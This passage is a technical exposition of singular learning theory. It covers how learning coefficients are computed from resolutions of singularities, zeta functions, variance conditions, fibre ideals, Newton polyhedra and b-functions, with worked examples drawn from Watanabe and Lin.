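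The logarithm comes from the arms of the cross. The part of the region xy < √ε between x and 2x has area √ε log 2, whatever x is, and the number of doublings between √ε and 1 grows like log(1/ε). W has to be compact because on the whole quadrant there would be infinitely many doublings, and the area would be infinite.

Watanabe also writes the volume law as a limit, λ = lim log V(ε)/log ε, and describes λ as a generalised dimension of the zero set. The quotient converges slowly if m > 1. For K = x²y², it is only 0.31 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.40 at ε = 10⁻¹², while λ is 0.5.

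### From the volume to the free energy

The same grouping by values of K gives

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt.

Substitute t = s/n. For large n, v(s/n) is close to a constant times (s/n)^(λ−1) (log n − log s)^(m−1). The factor e^(−s) keeps s from being large, so log n dominates log s, and the integral is approximately

constant · n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

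For K = x²y² the approximation is explicit:

(√π/4) n^(−1/2) (log n + 1.96),

with an error that is exponentially small in n. At n = 10,000, the slope of the negative logarithm against log n is ½ − 1/(log n + 1.96), or about 0.41. Anyone who estimates λ from such a slope and ignores the log log n term will find a value that is clearly too low, even with a million observations, where the slope is still 0.44.

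The marginal likelihood contains the random Kₙ in place of K. Shaowei Lin's thesis warns against confusing three quantities that generally differ: the average of the log integral with Kₙ, the log of its average, and the log of the integral with K. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log ∫ exp(−nKₙ) φ dw is at most −log ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw. The exponents k and h alone therefore give an upper bound on the average free energy. We need the second use of the theorem to show that the random part changes only the bounded term.

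### Why the choice of g does not matter

Different resolution maps g produce different exponents, but ζ is defined using only K, φ and W, so its largest pole and the order of that pole do not depend on g. This is what Watanabe means by calling λ and m birational invariants. Two resolutions of the same K differ only over its zero set, which has volume zero, and a birational invariant is a quantity that stays the same despite such differences.

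The zeta function also shows what becomes of the extra exponents that an unnecessary blow-up creates. Let K = x² on the unit square with a uniform prior, so that ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1). Blow up the origin anyway. The triangle y ≤ x corresponds to x = u, y = uv, where K = u² and the Jacobian is u. The triangle x ≤ y corresponds to y = u, x = uv, where K = u²v² and the Jacobian is again u. In both cases u and v run from 0 to 1, and the sum of the two integrals is

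1/(2z + 2) + 1/((2z + 2)(2z + 1)) = 1/(2z + 1).

The blow-up has added a hypersurface with ratio 1. Each integral has a pole at −1, but these poles cancel in the sum. The list of ratios therefore depends on g, and a ratio above the minimum need not correspond to a pole of ζ. As shown above, the pole at −λ cannot cancel.

λ does depend on W, as the cusp-shaped parameter set showed earlier. Shaowei Lin gives an example with straight edges, the function xy² on two small triangles with a corner at the origin. The threshold is 2/3 on the triangle 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 on the triangle 0 ≤ y ≤ x. Only the second has an edge along the line y = 0, where xy² vanishes to second order.

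### Values for the worked examples

The formula gives the learning coefficients from the exponents found in the blow-ups. The table is for a positive prior on a small region around the origin. It lists each distinct pair (k_j, h_j) once, except for the two lines of the cross.

| K | Pairs (k_j, h_j) | Ratios (h_j+1)/(2k_j) | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²y² | (1,0), (1,0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
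| x₁² + … + x_d² | (1,d−1) | d/2 | d/2 | 1 | d/2 |
| (x² − y³)² | (2,1), (3,2), (6,4), (1,0) | 1/2, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2 | 5/12 | 1 | 1 |
| (xy(x + y))² | (3,1), (1,0) | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + 8y⁴ | (1,1), (2,2) | 1, 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| z² + x²y⁴ | (1,1), (2,2) | 1, 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/2 |

For the cusp, only the last of the three blow-ups produces the minimum, so two of the mistakes described earlier change the answer. Stopping as soon as the curve is smooth gives 1/2, and dropping the earlier Jacobians in the third blow-up gives 1/6.

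A scaling argument confirms the value 5/12. Replacing (x, y) with (s³x, s²y) multiplies x² − y³ by s⁶ and areas by s⁵. Setting s = δ^(1/6) therefore maps the region |x² − y³| ≤ 1 in the plane onto the region |x² − y³| ≤ δ and multiplies its area by δ^(5/6). The first region extends to infinity along the curve, but its width there falls like y^(−3/2), so its area is finite. Since K ≤ ε means |x² − y³| ≤ √ε, the volume is proportional to ε^(5/12), without a logarithm. The argument fails for the cross because the width of the region |xy| ≤ 1 falls only like 1/y, so its area is infinite.

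Two rules give some of these values without a blow-up. Suppose that K₁ and K₂ depend on separate groups of parameters and that the prior is a product of a prior on each group. Then exp(−n(K₁ + K₂)) factorises, the integrals multiply, and the free energies add. So K₁ + K₂ has

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

For the product K₁K₂, the zeta functions multiply instead. The learning coefficient is then the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, with the multiplicity that belongs to it. If λ₁ = λ₂, the multiplicities add. Shaowei Lin proves both rules in this form.

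By the sum rule, a sum of d squares has learning coefficient d/2, because each square contributes 1/2. In x² + 8y⁴, the example from *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, x² contributes 1/2 and 8y⁴ contributes 1/4, so the total is 3/4. The last row of the table uses both rules. The product x²y⁴ has learning coefficient 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, and adding z² brings the total to 3/4. Leaving out the pair (2,2), which is easy to miss in the three-parameter blow-up, would give λ = 1.

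The parameters must be separate. For example, w² + w² = 2w² has λ = 1/2, not 1. When two functions share parameters, we can often still compare their learning coefficients. If K₁ ≤ cK₂ everywhere for some constant c > 0, then λ₁ ≤ λ₂ under the same prior, because K₂ < ε implies K₁ < cε. The nearly optimal region of K₁ is therefore at least as large as that of K₂, once the threshold is rescaled by c.

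### Factors of two and other conventions

Published values for the same example can differ by a factor of two because the learning coefficient here is computed from K, which for many models behaves like the square of a simpler function f. Geometers usually work with f itself. Fadinger-Held and Windisch find 5/6 for x² − y³ and 2/3 for xy(x + y), twice the values of 5/12 and 1/3 for the squares of these functions. The multiplicity is the same in both conventions. Their value for x₁² + … + x_d² is d/2, as in the table, because that function is already K.

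The same factor of two appears in the thresholds of ideals. For an ideal with generators f₁, …, f_r, Shaowei Lin uses the integral of (f₁² + … + f_r²)^(−z/2). If K is comparable to the sum of squares, the threshold of the ideal is therefore 2λ. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so the threshold is d.

The sign of z also varies. Watanabe integrates K^z and looks for the largest pole, which is negative. Lin, like Fadinger-Held and Windisch, integrates K^(−z) and looks for the smallest pole, which is positive. Both conventions give the same λ and m. Some statisticians plot twice the log marginal likelihood, which gives a slope of −2λ. The predicted slope of −1.5 in Drton and Plummer's simulation of normal mixtures therefore means λ = 3/4.

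Values from complex geometry are less safe to use, because no fixed factor converts them to real ones. For every d ≥ 2, the complex log canonical threshold of x₁² + … + x_d² is 1, while the real one is d/2.

You can check which convention a source on real thresholds uses by looking up or computing its value for a regular model with one parameter, which is 1/2 in Watanabe's convention. If the source gives 1, you need to halve its other values before using them as coefficients of log n.

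## Second use of the theorem: making the likelihood ratio divisible

The exponents k and h describe K, but the posterior and the marginal likelihood contain the sample average Kₙ. In the formula nKₙ = nK − √(nK) · ξₙ, the fluctuation ξₙ has no definite value where K = 0. The log density ratio f(x,w) is a separate function of w for every observation x, and ξₙ has a limit on the zero set only if √K divides all of these functions. A monomial form for K does not by itself guarantee this divisibility. Introductions to the theory often omit this step.

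### A different limit from every direction

The difficulty already arises in a regular model. Take the regression Y = aX₁ + bX₂ + noise, where X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent standard normal variables and the true values of a and b are 0. Then

f = ½(ax₁ + bx₂)² − y(ax₁ + bx₂), K = ½(a² + b²).

Approach the origin along the ray a = r cos θ, b = r sin θ, on which √K = r/√2. This gives

f/√K = √2 [ ½r(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ)² − y(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ) ].

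The first term in the bracket vanishes as r → 0, and the second does not depend on r. Summing over the sample, we find that ξₙ tends to

√2 (S₁ cos θ + S₂ sin θ), where S₁ = (1/√n) Σ YᵢX₁ᵢ and S₂ = (1/√n) Σ YᵢX₂ᵢ.

S₁ and S₂ are computed from the data and, for large n, are approximately independent standard normal variables. If S₁ = 1 and S₂ = −0.5, then as (a, b) approaches the origin, ξₙ tends to 1.41 along the positive a-axis, −0.71 along the positive b-axis and 0.5 along the diagonal between them. Because these limits differ, no value at the origin makes ξₙ continuous there.

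Dividing f by a coordinate does not help either, since neither a nor b divides it. But after the blow-up a = u, b = uv,

f = u [ ½u(x₁ + vx₂)² − y(x₁ + vx₂) ], K = ½u²(1 + v²),

and u divides f for every x and y. On the line u = 0 the bracket equals −y(x₁ + vx₂), which is continuous in v. Each slope v now has its own point, and the limit along the line of slope v is simply the value there. To make K an exact monomial, absorb the unit by using t = u√((1 + v²)/2) as a coordinate instead of u. Then K = t², and on t = 0 the quotient f/t is

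−√2 · y(x₁ + vx₂)/√(1 + v²),

which agrees with the limit found above, because a ray with slope v and a > 0 has cos θ = 1/√(1 + v²).

Two opposite rays have the same slope, so they lead to the same point, but their limits have opposite signs because √K is |t|, not t. Cutting the chart along t = 0, as in the earlier division into cubes, puts the two rays in different pieces.

The Gaussian argument, which never divides by √K, keeps the random part of nKₙ as a linear function of the parameters,

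nKₙ ≈ (n/2)(a² + b²) − √n(aS₁ + bS₂),

and needs only the limit of the random vector (S₁, S₂). As Watanabe's 2007 paper points out, the singular theory depends instead on the limit of a random function of u. In the example that function is just the vector (S₁, S₂) viewed from each direction in turn.

### Relatively finite variance

To prove divisibility in general we need some relation between f and K. The assumption is that for some constant c,

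E[f(X,w)²] ≤ cK(w) for every w in W,

where E is the average over the true distribution. Watanabe calls this relatively finite variance. Away from the zero set it costs nothing, since K is bounded below there and W is compact. In the regression example, with ρ² = a² + b², the left side is ρ² + ¾ρ⁴ and K is ½ρ², so the ratio is 2 + (3/2)ρ², which is bounded on any compact set.

The condition limits the noise in the log-likelihood ratio. The sum nKₙ has mean nK and variance at most nE[f²], hence at most c · nK. Its standard deviation is therefore at most a constant times the square root of its mean. Where nK is large, the mean is much larger than the standard deviation. The random fluctuations can be comparable to the mean only where nK is of order 1, and this region also contributes most of the integral of exp(−nK).

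### The proof

Work in one chart of the resolution, where K(g(u)) = u^(2k). The variance condition becomes

E[f(X,g(u))²] ≤ c · u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d).

Suppose k₁ > 0. Write u′ for the remaining coordinates u₂, …, u_d and expand in powers of u₁:

f(x,g(u)) = f₀(x,u′) + f₁(x,u′)u₁ + f₂(x,u′)u₁² + ….

1. Set u₁ = 0. The right side of the bound is zero, so E[f₀(X,u′)²] = 0. A non-negative quantity with average zero is zero almost everywhere, so f₀(x,u′) = 0 for almost every x.
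2. If k₁ > 1, divide f by u₁ and the bound by u₁². The quotient is f₁ + f₂u₁ + …, and the new bound still contains the positive power u₁^(2k₁−2). Let u₁ → 0. This gives E[f₁(X,u′)²] = 0, and f₁ vanishes too.
3. Continue up to f_(k₁−1). After k₁ divisions the bound contains no power of u₁, and the argument gives no information about f_(k₁). We have shown that f = u₁^(k₁)F with E[F²] ≤ c · u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d).
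4. Apply the same argument to F and u₂, and so on through the coordinates.

The result is

f(x,g(u)) = u^k a(x,u),

where a(x,u) is analytic in u and E[a(X,u)²] ≤ c. (The letter a is Watanabe's and has nothing to do with the regression parameter.) The induction is the one that divided ordinary analytic functions by monomials earlier, except that the bound now holds on average over x and not for each x separately.

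Conversely, if u^k divides f in every chart, with f = u^k a, then E[f²] = u^(2k)E[a²]. Since E[a²] is bounded on a compact set, the variance condition holds. The variance condition is therefore the weakest assumption that guarantees this divisibility.

A singular case shows the quotient at work. The three-parameter example from the section on blow-ups had two normal observations, here called D₁ and D₂, with means z and xy² after the first change of coordinates. Its log density ratio is

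f = ½(z² + x²y⁴) − zD₁ − xy²D₂.

Near the zero set the fluctuation depends on the ratio of z to xy², which can tend to anything. In the last chart of the table, z becomes xy²z, and

f = xy² [ ½xy²(1 + z²) − zD₁ − D₂ ].

The factor in front is the monomial with exponents k = (1,2,0), and the troublesome ratio has become the coordinate z.

For regression with normal noise there is a shortcut. Watanabe (2009), in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem*, divides the error of the regression function instead of f. Let r(x,w) be the model's regression function and r₀(x) the true one. With noise of unit variance, K is exactly ½E[(r − r₀)²], so the bound needed for the induction is an identity, and u^k divides r − r₀. Since

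f = ½(r − r₀)² − (y − r₀)(r − r₀),

it divides f as well.

### The standard form

The mean of a(X,u) follows from the definition of K. We have u^(2k) = E[f] = u^k E[a(X,u)], and cancelling gives

E[a(X,u)] = u^k

wherever u^k is nonzero, hence everywhere by continuity. On the zero set the mean is 0. Now define

ξₙ(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − a(Xᵢ,u)].

On the cubes, where u^k = √K, this agrees with the old fluctuation wherever K > 0, but it also has a value where K = 0. Averaging f = u^k a over the sample gives the standard form,

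nKₙ(g(u)) = nu^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u).

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) collects the formulas for K, f, and the prior with its Jacobian factor into one theorem, the "standard representation". The later asymptotics depend on the model only through these three formulas.

*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) defines ξₙ as the normalised sum of a(Xᵢ,u) − u^k but keeps the minus sign in the standard form. These are inconsistent, so one of the two signs has to change. The limit theorems still hold, because a Gaussian process with mean zero has the same distribution as its negative.

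### The Gaussian limit

At any finite set of points u, the ordinary central limit theorem shows that the values of ξₙ become jointly Gaussian. The posterior involves all points at once, so the proofs use a stronger theorem about random functions. Takamura and Aoyagi (2014), in *Singularities in learning theory and desingularization*, quote it from Watanabe's book. On a compact set, ξₙ converges in distribution, as a random continuous function, to a Gaussian process ξ with mean zero and covariance

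E[ξ(u)ξ(u′)] = E[a(X,u)a(X,u′)] − u^k u′^k,

where u and u′ are any two points, and each monomial takes its exponents from its own chart. Distance between functions here means the largest difference between their values. The theorem belongs to empirical process theory, and one can use it without its proof. What makes it plausible is that ξₙ is a power series in u with random coefficients. Each coefficient obeys the ordinary central limit theorem, and the high powers contribute little on a small enough region.

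For the two-parameter regression, the covariance between the limits along directions θ and θ′ is 2cos(θ − θ′). The variance is 2 in every direction because E[a(X,u)²] = 2 on the zero set whenever the model contains the truth.

We can now settle a point left open when K replaced Kₙ in the free energy. Let M be the largest value of |ξₙ|, and write s for nu^(2k). Since |√s · ξₙ| ≤ ½s + ½ξₙ²,

½s − ½M² ≤ nKₙ ≤ (3/2)s + ½M².

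If we replace nKₙ by either bound, the only randomness left is in the constant factor exp(±½M²), which comes outside the integral. The remaining integrals both shrink like n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). So the randomness changes the free energy by at most ½M² plus a constant, and M stays bounded in probability because ξₙ converges. Since ξₙ converges as a whole function, the remainder also has a limiting distribution. In the regression example with a positive continuous prior, completing the square shows that the random part of the remainder is −½(S₁² + S₂²), which is −½ times a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom.

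The standard form also applies to maximum likelihood. Minimising p² − pξₙ/√n over p = u^k gives −ξₙ²/(4n), provided that u^k can take both signs. The minimum of Kₙ is therefore about −1/(4n) times the largest ξₙ² on the zero set. Watanabe's 2022 review has 1/(2n) instead of 1/(4n), which seems to be too large by a factor of two. The regression example confirms the factor 1/(4n). The largest value of ξₙ² over all directions is 2(S₁² + S₂²), and least squares lowers Kₙ to −(S₁² + S₂²)/(2n), which is −1/(4n) times that value.

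### What function-valued analyticity adds

The proof above omitted details in two steps. We claimed that f₀(x,u′) vanishes for almost every x, but the exceptional set of x might depend on u′, and there are uncountably many u′. We also let u₁ tend to 0 inside an average.

The function-valued analyticity that Watanabe requires of f, described earlier, deals with both. In a chart, it gives f a power series

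f(x,g(u)) = Σ c_α(x)u^α

that converges in the L^s norm for some s ≥ 2, which allows the limit inside the average. And if f₀ is zero in mean square for every u′, then each of its coefficient functions c_α is zero almost everywhere. There are only countably many coefficients, so a single exceptional set of probability zero serves for all of them.

The quotient a(x,u) then has the same kind of series, which the limit theorem requires. Watanabe's 2007 paper bounds |c_α(x)| by M(x)/R^α, where M(x) is the largest value of |f| on a complex neighbourhood of the parameter set and R denotes the radii of convergence. On a smaller region, |a(x,u)| is therefore at most a constant times M(x), with the same constant for all u. Watanabe uses this to bound the sixth moments of the largest values of ξₙ and its gradient, and then to show that averages, such as the average generalisation error, converge as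 well as distributions. The value of s is chosen to meet such needs. The 2012 paper requires s ≥ 6, while Watanabe's 2010 paper, *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, requires s ≥ 8.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that when there are only finitely many possible observations, one of the integrability conditions follows from the others, because no probability exceeds 1 and every average is a finite sum.

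Analyticity of f is sufficient but not necessary. The 2007 paper remarks that the theorems also hold for a non-analytic f if f = u^k a and a has the properties that the lemmas establish, but adds that this factorisation can fail and is hard to check.

### When the variance condition holds

Suppose first that the model contains the truth. The model density p(x|w) equals q(x)e^(−f) and integrates to 1, so E[e^(−f)] = 1, and

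K = E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1].

The expression in the last bracket is never negative and is approximately ½f² for small f. If |f| ≤ L everywhere, it is at least ½e^(−L)f², so E[f²] ≤ 2e^L K and the condition holds.

With normal noise, f is unbounded, so no single bound L works. The proof in the 2007 paper instead averages only over those x for which |f| ≤ L throughout a neighbourhood in the chart. The division argument works on this set for each L, and as L grows the sets cover almost every x. The proof therefore establishes divisibility first and derives the variance condition from it.

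That proof is harder to follow than it needs to be. It splits the series for f into a part divisible by u^k and a remainder, and argues that the remainder divided by u^k would become infinite as u → 0, but this depends on the path u takes to 0. For example, u₂/u₁ is unbounded near the origin but tends to 0 along the curve u₂ = u₁². Dividing by one coordinate at a time, as above, avoids having to choose a path.

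If the truth is regular for the model, the condition holds even when the model does not contain the truth. Near the unique optimum w₀, K is at least a constant times |w − w₀|². Since f is analytic and vanishes at w₀, E[f²] is at most another constant times |w − w₀|².

In the remaining case, the problem is singular and the truth lies outside the model, and the condition can hold or fail. It holds, for instance, in the regression Y = abX + noise when the model assumes noise of variance 1, the real noise has variance 4 and the true value of ab is 0. As before, f = ½a²b²x² − abxy and K = ½a²b². The wrong variance only multiplies the main term of E[f²] by 4, so ab still divides f.

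### How the step fails without it

For a simple picture of failure, take one parameter w and

f = wX + w⁴,

where X has mean 0 and variance 1. Then K = w⁴ is already a monomial with k = 2, so the division would have to produce a factor w². But f/w² = X/w + w², which blows up at 0. The variance condition fails accordingly, since E[f²] = w² + w⁸ is much larger than w⁴ near 0. No substitution w = g(u) helps, because f becomes gX + g⁴, and g² does not divide it where g vanishes.

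With S = (1/√n) Σ Xᵢ, the sum is

nKₙ = nw⁴ + √n · wS.

The random term exceeds the mean until |w| reaches about n^(−1/6), where both are of order n^(1/3). The minimum is at w = −(S/(4√n))^(1/3), and its value is about −0.47 |S|^(4/3) n^(1/3). The free energy therefore contains a random term of order n^(1/3), which is much larger than the ¼ log n expected from K = w⁴. With a million observations, n^(1/3) is 100 and ¼ log n is about 3.5.

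This f is only schematic. It cannot be the log density ratio of an actual model, because the densities would not all integrate to 1. The 2010 paper on the "renormalizable condition", Watanabe's name there for a form of the variance condition, contains a genuine model with the same behaviour. The data are two independent standard normal variables x and y with true means (0,0). The model also has unit variances, but its means are restricted to the curve

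(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

The squared distance from the true means to a point on this curve is 1 + a⁴. The closest point is (0,1), and near it the curve almost follows the unit circle around the truth. Moving along the curve therefore changes the density to first order in a, since f contains the term −ax, but changes the distance from the truth only to fourth order, which gives K = ½a⁴.

Watanabe finds that the errors in this model are of order n^(−2/3), whereas the usual theory with λ = 1/4 would give order 1/n. For ordinary Bayesian prediction the leading term is negative, so on average the prediction is more accurate than the best single density in the model. This is possible because the posterior average of normal densities is not in the model and can lie closer to the truth.

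## Ideals and computer algebra for finding learning coefficients

Ideals help us find the value of λ for a particular model. K is usually a sum or integral of logarithms, which is awkward to resolve directly. A little algebra lets us replace K with a sum of squares of polynomials, and then replace those polynomials with simpler ones. In the examples below, lower-case letters such as x, y, a and b are again parameters.

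### Ideals and their generators

The ideal generated by functions f₁, …, f_r is the set of all combinations h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r, where the coefficients h_i are themselves functions, either polynomials or analytic functions on W. It is written ⟨f₁, …, f_r⟩. Different lists can generate the same ideal. For example, ⟨x + y, xy⟩ contains

y² = y(x + y) − xy,

and the same equation expresses xy through x + y and y². So ⟨x + y, xy⟩ = ⟨x + y, y²⟩.

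The polynomials x + y and y² are both zero only at the origin, as are x and y, but ⟨x, y⟩ is a larger ideal than ⟨x + y, y²⟩. It contains x, whereas the linear part of every polynomial in ⟨x + y, y²⟩ is a multiple of x + y. An ideal therefore records how fast functions vanish as well as where they vanish.

Hilbert's basis theorem says that every ideal of polynomials in finitely many variables has a finite list of generators. The same is true of power series that converge near a point. This helps when a model produces infinitely many polynomials, as the small network Y = a·tanh(bX) + c·tanh(dX) + noise does. If the true function is zero and we expand in powers of X, the coefficients of X, X³, X⁵, … are constants times

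p₀ = ab + cd, p₁ = ab³ + cd³, p₂ = ab⁵ + cd⁵, ….

By Hilbert's theorem, finitely many of these generate the whole ideal. Here the first two are enough, because

p_(j+2) = (b² + d²) p_(j+1) − b²d² p_j.

This is why K behaved like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)² when this network first appeared. For bounded inputs and small b and d, the regression function is p₀U + p₁V, where U and V are close to multiples of X and X³. Since X and X³ are linearly independent, the average of (p₀U + p₁V)² near the origin lies between two positive multiples of p₀² + p₁².

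### From K to a sum of squares

The last step uses the comparison rule from the section on λ: if K₁ ≤ cK₂ under the same prior, then λ₁ ≤ λ₂. If each function is at most a constant times the other, they have the same λ and m. The inequalities only need to hold near the zero set.

For a model with finitely many outcomes, let p_i(w) be the probability of outcome i and q_i its true value. With t_i = p_i/q_i, the identity K = E[f + e^(−f) − 1] from the previous section becomes

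K = Σ q_i (−log t_i + t_i − 1).

Near t = 1, the bracket lies between two positive constant multiples of (t − 1)², so K is comparable to Σ(p_i − q_i)². This sum is a polynomial whenever the p_i are polynomials.

Lin proves this under the assumption that every q_i is positive, and the result can fail without this assumption. Suppose a model gives a coin probability w of showing heads, but the coin always shows tails. Then K = −log(1 − w), which is close to w for small w, not w². With a uniform prior on [0,1], λ is 1, whereas w² would give 1/2.

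Now change the generators. If g_j = Σ h_ji f_i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g_j² ≤ (Σ h_ji²)(Σ f_i²).

The coefficients h_ji are bounded because W is compact, so Σg_j² is at most a constant times Σf_i². If the g_j generate the same ideal, the reverse inequality also holds, with its own constant. Replacing the f_i with the g_j therefore changes the sum of squares only by bounded factors, so λ and m depend only on the ideal and the prior.

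For example, when |y| ≤ 1, each of (x + y)² + x²y² and (x + y)² + y⁴ is at most three times the other. With s = x + y as a coordinate, the second becomes s² + y⁴, which has λ = 3/4, like the earlier example x² + 8y⁴. The larger ideal ⟨x, y⟩ gives λ = 1.

### Fibre ideals

Shaowei Lin extends the replacement to what he calls regularly parametrised models. These are regular models whose parameters η₁, …, η_r are analytic functions of new parameters w. Models with finitely many outcomes belong to this class, with probabilities as the η_j, and so do Gaussian models, with means and covariances. If the true distribution corresponds to η*, the fibre ideal is

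⟨η₁(w) − η₁*, …, η_r(w) − η_r*⟩.

The zero set of this ideal is the fibre over η*, the set of all w that map to η*. K has an invertible Hessian at η* as a function of η, so it is comparable to the sum of squares of the ideal's generators. The learning coefficient is then the smallest λ of this sum over all points of the fibre.

Lin's simplest singular example is a coin that is fair with probability t and otherwise shows heads with probability w. The probability of heads is t/2 + (1 − t)w. If its true value is 1/2, the fibre ideal is generated by (1 − t)(w − ½), since the polynomial for tails is just the negative of this one. K is comparable to the square of this product, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as for the cross.

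The fibre ideal also leads to a resolution of K itself. Lin's theorem assumes a map under which, in each chart, monomials generate the ideal and the Jacobian is a monomial times a unit. A simple combinatorial algorithm then chooses further blow-ups, along intersections of coordinate hyperplanes, that make a single monomial u^k generate the ideal in each chart. Each generator becomes u^k q_j. Since u^k is also a combination of the generators, the q_j cannot all vanish at the same point, and K is u^(2k) times a unit. The ideal ⟨z, xy²⟩ from the three-parameter example is already generated by monomials, so it needs only the second stage, which is the three blow-ups carried out earlier.

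A data set on 132 schizophrenic patients shows what the method gains. A 3 × 3 table records how often relatives visited and how long recovery took. The model supposes two hidden groups of patients and has nine parameters:

p_ij = t a_i b_j + (1 − t) c_i d_j.

Suppose first that visits and recovery are in truth independent. In Lin (2010), in *Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, the worked case is the parameter with t = ½ and all other probabilities equal to 1/3. After a change of generators and coordinates, the ideal there is

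⟨b₁, b₂, c₁, c₂, a₁d₁, a₁d₂, a₂d₁, a₂d₂⟩.

The four single coordinates contribute ½ each. The squares of the four products add up to (a₁² + a₂²)(d₁² + d₂²), which contributes 1 with multiplicity 2. Together these give λ = 3 and m = 2.

The learning coefficient of the model also depends on the other optimal parameters for the same true distribution, those with t = 0 or t = 1, where one group is empty. Lin finds the value 5/2 there. If visits and recovery are dependent but the model still contains the truth, λ is 7/2, while BIC always uses 9/2. For the table, the exact log marginal likelihood is −273.19. BIC gives −280.80, and replacing 9/2 by 7/2 gives −275.92. Both approximations use the fitted distribution in place of the unknown truth and ignore the bounded term.

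### Blowing up an ideal

One can blow up along an ideal ⟨f₁, …, f_r⟩ as well as along a point or subspace. Away from the common zeros of the f_i, the map w ↦ [f₁(w) : … : f_r(w)] sends each w to a point of projective space. The blow-up is the graph of this map together with its limit points. In the i-th chart every f_j is a multiple of f_i, so f_i alone generates the ideal. If the f_i are coordinates, this is the ordinary blow-up along a subspace.

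The drawback is that the new space may be singular. Take ⟨x, y²⟩, which belongs to K = x² + y⁴. In one chart x = sy², the Jacobian is y², and

K = y⁴(s² + 1),

so a single step produces the decisive pair k = h = 2. In the other chart y² = sx. This equation describes a cone in (x, y, s)-space, and no pair of local coordinates covers a neighbourhood of its vertex. The exponents k and h have no meaning there until further blow-ups remove the vertex. Hironaka's procedure avoids the problem by blowing up only along smooth centres, at the price of more steps.

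### Newton polyhedra

When monomials generate the ideal, λ can be found without any blow-up. Mark the exponents of each generator as a point in d-dimensional space, add all points that are at least as large in every coordinate, and take the convex hull. This is the Newton polyhedron. Let t be the smallest number for which (t, …, t) lies in it. Then the sum of squares has

λ = 1/(2t),

and m is d minus the dimension of the smallest face containing (t, …, t). If the prior or a Jacobian contributes a factor |w^h|, use t(h₁ + 1, …, h_d + 1) instead.

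Lin uses the ideal ⟨x⁴, x²y, xy³, y⁴⟩ as an example. The diagonal meets its Newton polyhedron at t = 8/5, on the edge from (2,1) to (0,4), so λ = 5/16 and m = 1. With a prior proportional to |x| near the origin, the ray instead meets the polyhedron at the corner (2,1) at t = 1, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The formula describes a monomial change of variables. The edge lies on the line 3α + 2β = 8. If x has a factor of u³ and y has a factor of u², then every generator is divisible by u⁸ and the Jacobian has a factor of u⁴. So k = 8 and h = 4, and the ratio (h + 1)/(2k) is 5/16.

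For other ideals, the polyhedron of all monomials that occur in the generators gives only an upper bound on λ. Only finitely many of these monomials matter, by Hilbert's theorem. Near the origin, each generator is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the monomials, so the comparison rule applies in one direction, but the other direction can fail because terms cancel. The three-parameter example has the ideal ⟨xy + z, xy²⟩ in its original coordinates. The polyhedron depends only on xy and z, so t = 1/2 and λ ≤ 1. But the two terms of xy + z cancel where z = −xy, and K is much smaller there than x²y² + z². Taking xy + z as the new z turns the ideal into ⟨z, xy²⟩, for which t = 2/3 and λ = 3/4. This change of coordinates replaces all three blow-ups if only λ and m are needed.

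Lin gives a test for whether the bound is exact. For each bounded face of the polyhedron, one keeps only the terms of the generators whose exponents lie on that face. If, for every such face, the shortened generators have no common zero with all coordinates nonzero, the bound is exact. Monomial ideals always pass this test, but the ideal ⟨xy + z, xy²⟩ fails it on the edge joining the exponents of xy and z.

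The polyhedron also gives a bound that holds in any coordinates. If the Fisher information matrix has rank r at an optimal parameter in the interior of W and the prior is positive there, then λ ≤ (r + d)/4. The bound equals d/2 for a regular model and is exact for s² + y⁴.

The tanh network needs both tools. In the original coordinates the polyhedron gives λ ≤ 1. Blow up b = d = 0 with b = u and d = uv, which has Jacobian u, and use s = a + cv as a coordinate in place of a. The generators become us and u³(s − cv(1 − v²)), and subtracting u² times the first from the second leaves

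⟨us, u³cv(1 − v²)⟩.

When v is not 0, 1 or −1, the ideal is ⟨us, u³c⟩. The exponents of (u, s, c) are (1,1,0) and (3,0,1), and the Jacobian makes the ray t(2,1,1). The ray enters the polyhedron at t = 3/4, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1. At the three special values of v, one more coordinate multiplies the second generator, but t does not change. The other chart gives the same values by symmetry. So λ = 2/3 near the origin, compared with d/2 = 2.

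### The b-function

The b-function, on which Watanabe relied in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, gives another way to find where the zeta function can have poles. Start from its defining equation, D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z, where D is a differential operator. Multiply by the prior, integrate over W and move the derivatives onto the prior by partial integration, assuming that the prior vanishes near the boundary. The result is

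b(z) ζ(z) = ∫ K^(z+1) · D*φ dw,

where D* is the operator that partial integration produces. The right-hand side converges one unit further to the left than ζ, so dividing by b(z) extends ζ. Repeating this shows that every pole is a root of b or such a root minus a positive integer.

For K = x₁² + … + x_d², the operator is the sum of the second derivatives, and

b(z) = (2z + 2)(2z + d).

The roots of b are −1 and −d/2. With four parameters, the larger root is −1, but λ = 2 because −1 is not a pole of the real integral. The roots are therefore only candidate poles, and each one needs a separate check. The b-function also does not make the log density ratio divisible by u^k. A first reader can skip the b-function, because a resolution gives both the poles and the divisibility.

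### What computers can find

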